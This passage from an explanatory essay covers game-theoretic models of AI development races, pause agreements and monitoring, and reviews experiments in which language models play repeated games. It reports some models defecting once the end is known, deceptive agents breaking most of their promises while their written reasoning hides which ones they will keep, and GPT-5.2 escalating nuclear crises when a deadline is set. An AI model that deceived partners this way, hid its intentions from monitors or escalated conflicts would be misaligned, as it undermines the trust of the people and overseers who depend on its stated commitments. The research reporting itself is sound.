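Restraint may still fail if being first is very valuable. The last column applies the RAND example's payoffs to each six-month round and shows the largest first-mover gap at which a government would rather hold back, assuming restraint continues afterwards. The limit falls from about 6,300 now to 240 in three years. If the gap is 1,000, both governments have reason to hold back now, but both can work out that this reason will disappear in about two years. Restraint today is therefore poor evidence that the same incentives will hold later.

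*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, describes a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The delay would keep the hazard low for years, but if everyone expected it to end on schedule, they would share a date from which to reason backwards. The scenario relies on more than reputation, however. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". If a country can destroy a cheat's computers before the cheat finishes its system, it can punish a breach without needing later rounds.

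### People in a race with a random end

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a race of this kind for money. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs as companies competing for "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The payoffs in each round, in experimental points, also favoured unsafe development:

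| | Other plays safe | Other plays unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Every race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player with the most steps then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

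From the second round on, people chose unsafe development 58 per cent of the time:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found no difference. People's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, also did not predict how often they chose unsafe development.

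The 10 per cent group played significantly less safely than the others in a simple comparison. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference in play was not significant once they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

The rival's last move was a much better predictor of unsafe choices. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe as after a safe move. People who opened with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

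The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players had chosen safety, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. This estimate was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The estimated effect was reversed after a player's own unsafe choice, when players who were further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan any of these analyses in advance, and they caution that one move may not have caused the next.

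Even with an uncertain end, no threat could have made complete safety an equilibrium for self-interested players in any of the groups in this race. Two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points each. Suppose one of them switched to unsafe development in round 5, the first round that might be the last, and kept it up. The other could race too, but both would then advance at the same speed, and the one who switched first would stay half a step ahead. Even after allowing for setbacks, that player could expect about 81 points when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 64 when it was 90 per cent.

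Fernández Domingos and Han reach a more hopeful result for the highest risk. They find that starting safe and then copying the rival is the only equilibrium among four simple strategies. But those four don't include playing safe for four rounds and then racing.

It matters whether a lead in the race lasts. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a rival can cancel the cheat's advantage by accelerating in the next round. In the experiment, the rival could only stop the lead from growing and could narrow it only if the cheat slowed down. Real developers probably fall in between, since a laggard can copy published methods or steal a model but can't recover the months the leader has already spent using its own model.

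The experiment can't show how much the random end mattered, because all three groups faced the same one. Testing that would have required a group that knew it would play exactly nine rounds. In addition, a reckless winner endangered only its own earnings. People might have been more careful if a setback had ruined their rival too, as c does in the RAND model, or they might have taken more risks because someone else would share the loss.

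## When racing itself changes the end

In the RAND model, racing makes the arrival of AGI more dangerous but doesn't change the chance that it arrives in any given round. If players can't influence that chance, a higher one only reduces the future they stand to lose. If racing raises it, a player who races also shortens the expected time left to enjoy the gains, so racing has a downside even if nobody retaliates.

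Suppose the hazard in the running game is always 10 per cent, and one player's partner always cooperates, even after the player defects. Constant cooperation brings the player 3/0.1 = 30 points and constant defection brings 5/0.1 = 50, so with no retaliation to fear, the player does better to defect. Now suppose the game ends in a disaster, and any defection raises the chance of disaster in that round to 20 per cent. Constant defection then brings only 5/0.2 = 25 points, so the player does better to cooperate even though the partner never retaliates.

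If the partner is already defecting, the danger gives a player no reason to cooperate. The hazard is 20 per cent either way, and a player who cooperates gets 0 a round instead of 1. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the race to AGI is like this second case. In Tan's winner-takes-all race, a country that waits will either lose its independence to the winner or suffer the same catastrophe as everyone else. The harm from catastrophe enters both countries' payoffs equally, so it cancels out when they compare deploying with waiting, however large it is. A worse catastrophe deters nobody and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The argument assumes that the rival is already racing and that holding back alone makes nobody safer.

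### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, rather than assuming that the rival will race. Each can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and can change it at any time. Safety research raises the maximum safe level of capability at a fixed fraction g of full development speed. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below this level. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

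Developing at full speed makes a firm's own profits grow at a rate α and its rival's shrink at a smaller rate β. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. If two equally advanced firms on the threshold pace themselves, meaning that they advance exactly as fast as safety does, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk. If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face a hazard λ. As multiples of current yearly profits, the two paths are worth

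pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the extra growth both firms get from racing, so pacing is better when the hazard exceeds it. If the hazard rises as the firms move further above the threshold, λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

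If one unit of time in Fudenberg and Koh's main example is ten years, α is 20 per cent a year, β is 10 per cent, r is 30 per cent, g is one half and the effective hazard is 9 per cent. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth but also brings the hazard. Pacing is worth 1/0.25 = 4 years of current profits, and racing 1/0.29 = 3.45 years.

### When firms will actually hold back

Both firms may prefer joint pacing and still end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies that depend only on how advanced the firms and safety research are now, and ignore how the firms have behaved. They find three regions:

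| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff is also the condition for joint pacing to be worth more than racing. A firm that starts level with its rival can secure the racing payoff by racing, whatever the rival does. If that payoff is worth more than joint pacing, no threat can keep the firms pacing.

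The upper cutoff describes what one firm would do against a rival that always races. A leader that slows to the pace of safety gives up (1 − g)α of growth, or 10 percentage points in the example, and avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up. Suppose the leader is on the threshold and its rival is a year of full-speed work behind. If the leader paces, the rival catches up in two years. Pacing is worth 3.70 years of current profits to the leader if both firms pace after that, but 3.40 if both race. Racing from the start is worth 3.45, so the leader should pace only if it expects its rival to pace after catching up.

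Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows. Tan's cancellation does not occur here because only the more advanced firm creates the risk, so a leader that slows makes both firms safer until the rival catches up. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar case in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe while the laggard races to catch up.

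Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 1 and 2 per cent a year if g is 0.9 instead of 0.5. But if firms let capabilities get too far ahead of safety, they may not want to wait for safety to catch up. With a constant hazard of 9 per cent above the threshold, two firms that are level with each other would rather keep racing than pause if safety needs more than about 15 months to catch up.

Reputation can also sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger strategy, which punishes cheating with permanent racing, works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. They assume that the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, which makes the threat to race credible. The firms respond to each other instantly, so a firm that cheats gains no head start and each firm only has to compare permanent pacing with permanent racing.

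### A head start that stays hidden

Real firms can develop a model internally for months before anyone outside knows how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before new capabilities are deployed and rivals can see them. During the lag, a firm that cheats can race while its rival is still pacing. After the lag, the rival can race too, but only at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap. With g at one half, a two-year lag gives the cheating firm a permanent lead equal to one year of full-speed work.

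The table applies their formula to the example, with a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Yearly hazard from racing | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

The lag acts like a longer round, except that the cheat keeps its lead after the rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR.

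Earlier detection doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot resume racing once they stop, and that learn a rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each firm fears that the other may be a type that never stops. In one example, racing brings disaster within a year on average, and each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, both can agree to stop at once, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. Somewhat faster news makes waiting safer, so each firm wants the other to stop first, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Restraint becomes possible again only when the average delay falls below about seven months, which is short enough for a firm to stop first and expect a willing rival to follow.

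### Growing compute shortens the time to respond

Even if the gap between two rivals stays fixed, one of them may be able to close it faster as time passes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a 36-month pause in which two countries stop improving their most capable AI but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes development late in the pause has more of it to use than one that resumes early.

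In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind. If it broke the pause at the start, it would need 12 months to overtake the leader, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader's ideas and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader would have that time to discover the breach and respond. But computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year, so the follower would need only 8.6 months if it broke the pause after 12 months, and 5.7 if it did so after 24.

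Gan combines this shrinking window with a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and both get 1.0.

Cheating therefore gains 0.7 (from 2.5 to 3.2) if it goes undetected, but being caught in time lowers the payoff by 2.2 (from 3.2 to 1.0). It stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. If inspectors detect a secret programme at an average rate of m per month and the window is w months, m × w must be at least 0.383, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

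The countries will also accept only so much monitoring. It costs each of them 27m, and the agreement is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more to each than a race, so m can't exceed 1.5/27 = 0.0556. At that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

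The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation supportable through month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

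Matched safety research makes a completed pause less likely to end in catastrophe, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation doesn't break down at month 31.8. From then on, the pause is due to end before a secret programme could catch up, so Gan's game no longer applies.

These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up 4.4 months after the pause starts, so no agreement could begin at the main example's monitoring costs.

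Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheats undetected from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final milestone matters, the follower gains much less by cheating than Gan assumes.

Another problem is that Gan analyses each review of the agreement separately and assumes that complying is worth 2.5 at each one. If both governments can work out that the agreement will fail at month 18.9, complying is worth less to them from the start. If it were worth 2.2 and the other payoffs were unchanged, the critical window would be 13.6 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day. The agreement could then unravel from its predictable end, much as cooperation does in a game with a known last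 round. A shorter pause that both sides expect to complete might avoid this, and limiting the growth of computing power would address the cause directly.

### A breach that leaves a lasting lead

The two models make very different assumptions about what a cheat can win and how the other side can respond:

| | Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model | Gan's agreement game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning | A lead raises profits but never ends the rivalry | An unanswered breakout wins full strategic control |
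| Shared disaster | Depends only on the more advanced firm | 10% risk if both pause, 20% if one advances, 40% if both do |
| Detection | Certain, after a fixed lag | Random, and each side pays for it |
| Punishment | The rival races for ever | The rival restarts if it finds out in time, and can do nothing later |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm racing alone is as dangerous as two firms racing. If the hazard is high enough, a firm gains nothing by cheating, even if its rival would never retaliate. In Gan's game, the risk of catastrophe is half as high when one country races alone as when both do, so deterrence depends on the other country's willingness to double its own risk by racing too.

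Greater danger can therefore weaken restraint in Gan's game. In the scenario behind Gan's model of AI progress, a full race from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let a breakout succeed than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible. Cooperation can therefore be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

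A cheat may get a bad reputation but keep the lead it gained by cheating. If, in the running game, that lead earns it b extra points in every later round of mutual defection, the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to 2/(4 − b), which is 0.67 if b is 1 and 0.8 if b is 1.5. Once b reaches 2, the lead cancels the whole punishment, and no δ is high enough. Above 2, a longer future makes cheating more attractive, because the cheat benefits from its lead for more rounds.

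Research on conflict has found this reversal in theory and in the laboratory. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that valuing the future more can make a conflict more wasteful. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, studied rivals whose later positions depend on whether they fight or settle. Their model predicted that rivals would fight more as the future became more important, and people in their experiment did.

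Shared danger can prevent the reversal. In the pacing model, a firm with a lasting lead is still exposed to the disaster that its racing makes more likely, so a patient firm has more to lose by cheating. If the hazard is 7 per cent a year, the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained rises from 2.0 to 3.2 years when the discount rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent.

In Gan's game, a cheat either wins outright or, if the other side finds out in time, goes back to an equal contest. It never has both a lasting lead and an angry rival able to respond. If a cheat caught in time could still expect 60 per cent of the control at stake, its payoff under Gan's formulas would be 1.24 instead of 1.0. The critical window would lengthen to about 8 months, and the agreement would fail between months 14 and 15 instead of at month 18.9.

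Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on AI chips that could verify compliance with agreements, express the lead as the first cheat's chance of winning the race that follows. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (cheat's chance of winning) < 1.

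If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the agreement is stable unless cheating first gives a country more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56 per cent, so even a small lasting lead could break the agreement. Raising the chance of catastrophe to a third brings the limit up to 75 per cent. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes racing more tempting than their formula implies.

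## How AI models behave under random and fixed endings

Governments and firms may leave some of these choices to AI agents, so it matters whether the agents show restraint when they can expect a long future and abandon it when they can't. Researchers have studied this by telling large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the prompt how a repeated game will end and then having them play it. Some models react sharply to a shorter future, others hardly react, and at least one reacts to wording about a future that doesn't exist.

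### Tournaments with a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A typical tournament began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as grim trigger and tit-for-tat, and two copies each of a Google model and an OpenAI model. Over five phases, everyone played everyone else, and then strategies that scored well gained copies while weak ones lost them. Before each move, the prompt gave the model the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after that round.

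The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated and how much a player could expect to lose by cheating a grim-trigger partner. The gain from cheating is always 2 points.

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected loss from cheating | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18 points | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 6 points | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.7 points | 2% | 96% |

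Steady cooperation is an equilibrium in the first two rows but not in the third, and Gemini's behaviour fits this well. But nothing between 25 and 75 per cent was tested, so we can't tell whether Gemini switches near the theoretical limit of 50 per cent.

Hostile opponents can't fully explain why Gemini's cooperation collapsed when each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last. By the final phase, the only players left were copies of Gemini and a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting, but each model received only the history of its current match, which didn't include this information. Matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves, made before the opponent had done anything.

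GPT-4o mini cooperated most when a match was unlikely to continue, and it had died out by the third phase. Its average score per move was still close to Gemini's (2.17 against 2.21). It earned its points in the first two phases, when cooperators were still common. The rule for adding and removing copies magnified small differences in score.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also describe the OpenAI model as becoming more forgiving when the chance of ending rose from 10 to 25 per cent. Its overall cooperation barely changed, but its responses to exploitation did. After a partner had exploited it, it cooperated in the next round 19 per cent of the time instead of 16. After it had exploited a partner, it went back to cooperating 56 per cent of the time instead of 33. I wouldn't make much of this, since they ran each tournament only once and these situations were rare for a model that mostly cooperated.

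The broader contrast between the two companies' models is more believable because older versions showed it too. When the chance of ending rose from 10 to 25 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation fell from 63 to 47 per cent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell only from 81 to 80.

### Do the stated reasons drive the choice?

The models explained each move before making it, producing nearly 32,000 explanations. Two other language models classified a tenth of these by whether they referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the length or possible end of the match. Where the two classifiers agreed, 95 per cent of Gemini's explanations contained such a reference, compared with 76 per cent of the OpenAI models'.

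A breakdown by chance of ending gives different totals, about 70 and 58 per cent, so only the rough contrast is reliable. Gemini mentioned the horizon in 65 per cent of its explanations when the chance of ending was 10 per cent, 55 per cent when it was 25, and 99 per cent when it was 75. The OpenAI figures fell from 58 to 43 to 30 per cent, but the 30 per cent is only three explanations out of ten.

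Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' explanations shape their moves. Their best evidence is one case in the sample from the 75 per cent tournament, where Gemini mentioned the horizon and still cooperated. It had wrongly calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, which would be correct if the chance of ending were 25 per cent rather than 75, and cooperating made sense given that estimate.

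A later experiment gives a reason to doubt that agents' explanations are usually complete, and one telling mistake doesn't show that they are. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, told some agents to deceive their partners and examined rounds in which these agents had promised to cooperate. A simple classifier using the agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at identifying the promises they meant to keep. A classifier using the model's internal activity separated those promises from the others almost perfectly. The test is small, because the agents meant to keep only 25 of 1,261 promises, but it is a reason for caution about using an agent's written reasoning to predict how it will treat the last round.

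### One game with two descriptions

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used six language models to repeat Dal Bó's comparison of games with random and fixed endings and equal average length. They used the payoffs from his game A, in which cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.54.

The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative. When δ is 0, the game always stops after one round, so the table's first two columns describe the same game.

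| | Exactly one round | "Random" end, δ = 0 | Exactly four rounds | Random end, δ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dal Bó's students | 10 | 9 | 21 | 38 |
| Six models together | 16 | 33 | 24 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 | 38 | 100 | 31 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 | 25 | 63 | 41 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 31 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 3 | 21 | 14 |
| o1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

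The models seem to behave like people only in the last two columns, where a random end raises their average cooperation by 14 points, compared with 16 for the students. In the first two columns, the models' cooperation differs by 17 points between two descriptions of a single round that the students treated as the same game.

The whole average effect comes from the two Claude models. The other four cooperated slightly less often with a random end (14 per cent of the time) than with four fixed rounds (18 per cent).

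Claude 3.5 is the clearest case of a model reacting to the prompt's wording. Judging by the percentages, each model made about 32 moves in each one-round condition. Claude 3.5 cooperated in all of them when the prompt gave a continuation probability of zero, and in 12 when the prompt specified one round. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future in a prompt triggers cooperation whether or not more rounds will follow.

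Longer expected futures had little effect on the models' cooperation. Raising δ, the probability of another round, from 0 to 0.75 added less than 5 points to the models' cooperation, compared with 28 points for the students. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less at 0.75 than at 0.5, although only 0.75 is high enough to support cooperation in this game.

The models built for step-by-step reasoning, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, defected almost every time. Standard game theory predicts this when the game lasts exactly one or four rounds, but at a δ of 0.75 they could have sustained cooperation, which would have earned both players nearly twice as much per round. Claude 3.7 also reasoned at length before answering but cooperated far more, so reasoning alone doesn't determine how a model plays.

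### Two hundred guaranteed rounds

An agent can ignore the future because of how it chooses its moves. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, had copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other for 200 guaranteed rounds, then with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs were 5, 3, 0 and −5, so the grim-trigger threshold was 0.4.

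Kang compared three ways of choosing a move. In the first, the model answered directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the partner's next move and then picked the better reply for that round. In the third, it judged which strategy the partner was following, and a separate program simulated later rounds and picked the plan that earned the most.

In one experiment, the model was prompted to expect a partner who would cooperate, retaliate for three rounds after a breach and then forgive. In rounds 190 to 200, which Kang scored, pairs that used the simulation cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time, and the other two kinds of pair never cooperated.

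The second method failed because an agent that looks only one round ahead will defect even when a thousand rounds remain. The third method's success is weaker evidence about the language model than it seems, because ordinary code did the planning and made the choice.

Kang also proves that, under certain assumptions, agents who learn their partners' strategies and respond to them well end up close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. That equilibrium can be permanent defection, so the proof doesn't show that these agents will exercise restraint.

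The experiment can't show what effect the random ending had. Of the eleven rounds that count, only round 200 had any chance of being the last. Kang describes a matched game with a fixed ending as the way to isolate that effect, but the reported results don't include such a game.

### The tenth round of ten

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. The tests included prisoner's dilemmas and similar games with exactly ten rounds. The prompt stated the number of rounds, so the models could recognise the last one.

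| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% | 56–57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round 9 and then stopped completely. Affonso compares this pattern with the reputation building that Kreps and colleagues described. People in comparable experiments usually still cooperate between 10 and 20 per cent of the time in the last round.

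Before the last round, the two kinds of model behave much alike. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5 per cent after a defection. Gemini 3 Pro did so 78 and 3 per cent of the time, respectively. A partner who had watched either model for nine rounds would have seen it reward cooperation and punish cheating, with little warning of how it would play the last round.

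Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may not have applied backward induction. Affonso tested these larger models only against programs with fixed strategies, some of which always defect. Part of the fall from 99 to 57 per cent may therefore be retaliation, and the Claude models may cooperate more often in the last round with a partner that has cooperated.

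Gemini's approach also benefited from facing opponents with fixed strategies. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and cheating in the tenth is the best reply. Against another Gemini 3 Pro, cooperation might begin to unravel, but Affonso did not run games between these larger models, so we can't tell whether it would. Each larger model also played each opponent only once per game, so the percentages are rough.

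### Mistakes and messages

Accidents can end cooperation even when the stated future is long enough to support it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told copies of Gemma 3, a small Google model, that each round had a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that chance exceeds both the grim-trigger threshold and the stricter risk-dominance threshold. The computer also reversed one move in ten, so a defection might be a mistake.

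In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, and by about round 20 both were defecting permanently. In a similar game with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17, one said it hoped to cooperate again, and both cooperated from round 18. Across all games between agents not told to be kind or deceitful, the chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9 per cent without messages to 22 per cent with them.

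Tirapongprasert and colleagues never varied the horizon, and they described it falsely to the agents. They stated a 70 per cent chance of another round, but every game lasted 30 rounds. If the chance had really been 70 per cent, only about one game in 31,000 would have lasted that long. An agent that learnt from experience would have concluded that the game was likely to go on for longer than it had been told, and so would have had more reason to make peace, but the silent pair in the example did the opposite.

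Messages are useful between honest agents, but deceptive agents can easily send false ones. The agents instructed to deceive broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. Rival governments would have to find out which kind of agent they were dealing with before a promise about the last round could reassure them.

### A nuclear crisis with a deadline

The games so far are abstract, and the prompt states the payoffs in points. In a 2026 simulation by Kenneth Payne, one of the two researchers who ran the tournaments, language models faced each other in nuclear crises. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline.

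One model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, escalated far more in games with a deadline. Payne recorded the most severe step it took in each game, on a scale where higher numbers mean greater escalation. The median was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in those with a deadline. Its rivals misread its earlier restraint, much as a partner might misread nine rounds of cooperation from Gemini 3 Pro.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a decisive encounter, and the result is in the direction theory predicts. But the evidence is weak. Each median describes at most a dozen games, and the deadlines came with particular crisis scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have pushed GPT-5.2 towards escalation. For example, a state about to lose territory permanently could respond drastically even without a deadline.

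The open-ended games stopped after 40 turns at the latest, so the comparison is between a near, prominent end and a distant one.

A better test would run the same crisis many times and change only the sentence about the deadline. Running a language model again costs much less than paying students, so there is no good reason for samples this small.

### Agents acting for states or firms

Two governments might delegate their dealings to agents, one that behaves like GPT-4o mini and one that behaves like Gemini 2.5 Flash. While the hazard is low, both agents mostly cooperate and relations look stable. If the hazard rises to 75 per cent a round, the first agent keeps cooperating and gets 0 a round, while the second defects and gets 5. Neither government would have learnt of this difference while the hazard was low.

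The instructions matter as well as the model. In all of these experiments, the researchers told the agent how the game would end, either as a probability or as a number of rounds. A real agent would have to estimate this from uncertain evidence or rely on its government's prompt, which its rival couldn't see. Claude 3.5 cooperated 38 per cent of the time under one description of the same single round and 100 per cent under another, so a harmless-looking edit to a prompt could unintentionally change how much restraint an agent shows.

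It is hard to say how far these results carry over to real negotiations, because the prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and models recognise it. Gemini's explanations in the tournaments refer to tit-for-tat by name and repeat the usual account of why it succeeds. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but the payoffs still identify the game. A model that knows the standard answer to this puzzle may not apply it to a dispute over chip exports, where no option is labelled as defection.

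The abstract games also don't test what happens when the last round has much higher stakes than the others, because their payoffs stay the same throughout. A model that loses points in them loses nothing it could have used later. The stakes in Payne's crises are enormous, but only within the story.

Newer models have also come out since these studies, and past changes are a poor guide to how the newer ones behave. In Affonso's data, cooperation by OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent over a similar period.

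Such shifts are a problem for restraint based on reputation, which assumes that whoever built the record is still making the choices. A government that upgrades its agent keeps its name and treaties, but the new version may behave differently near the end. Rivals would have reason to treat the new version as unfamiliar and, if enough time remained, test it on small matters first.
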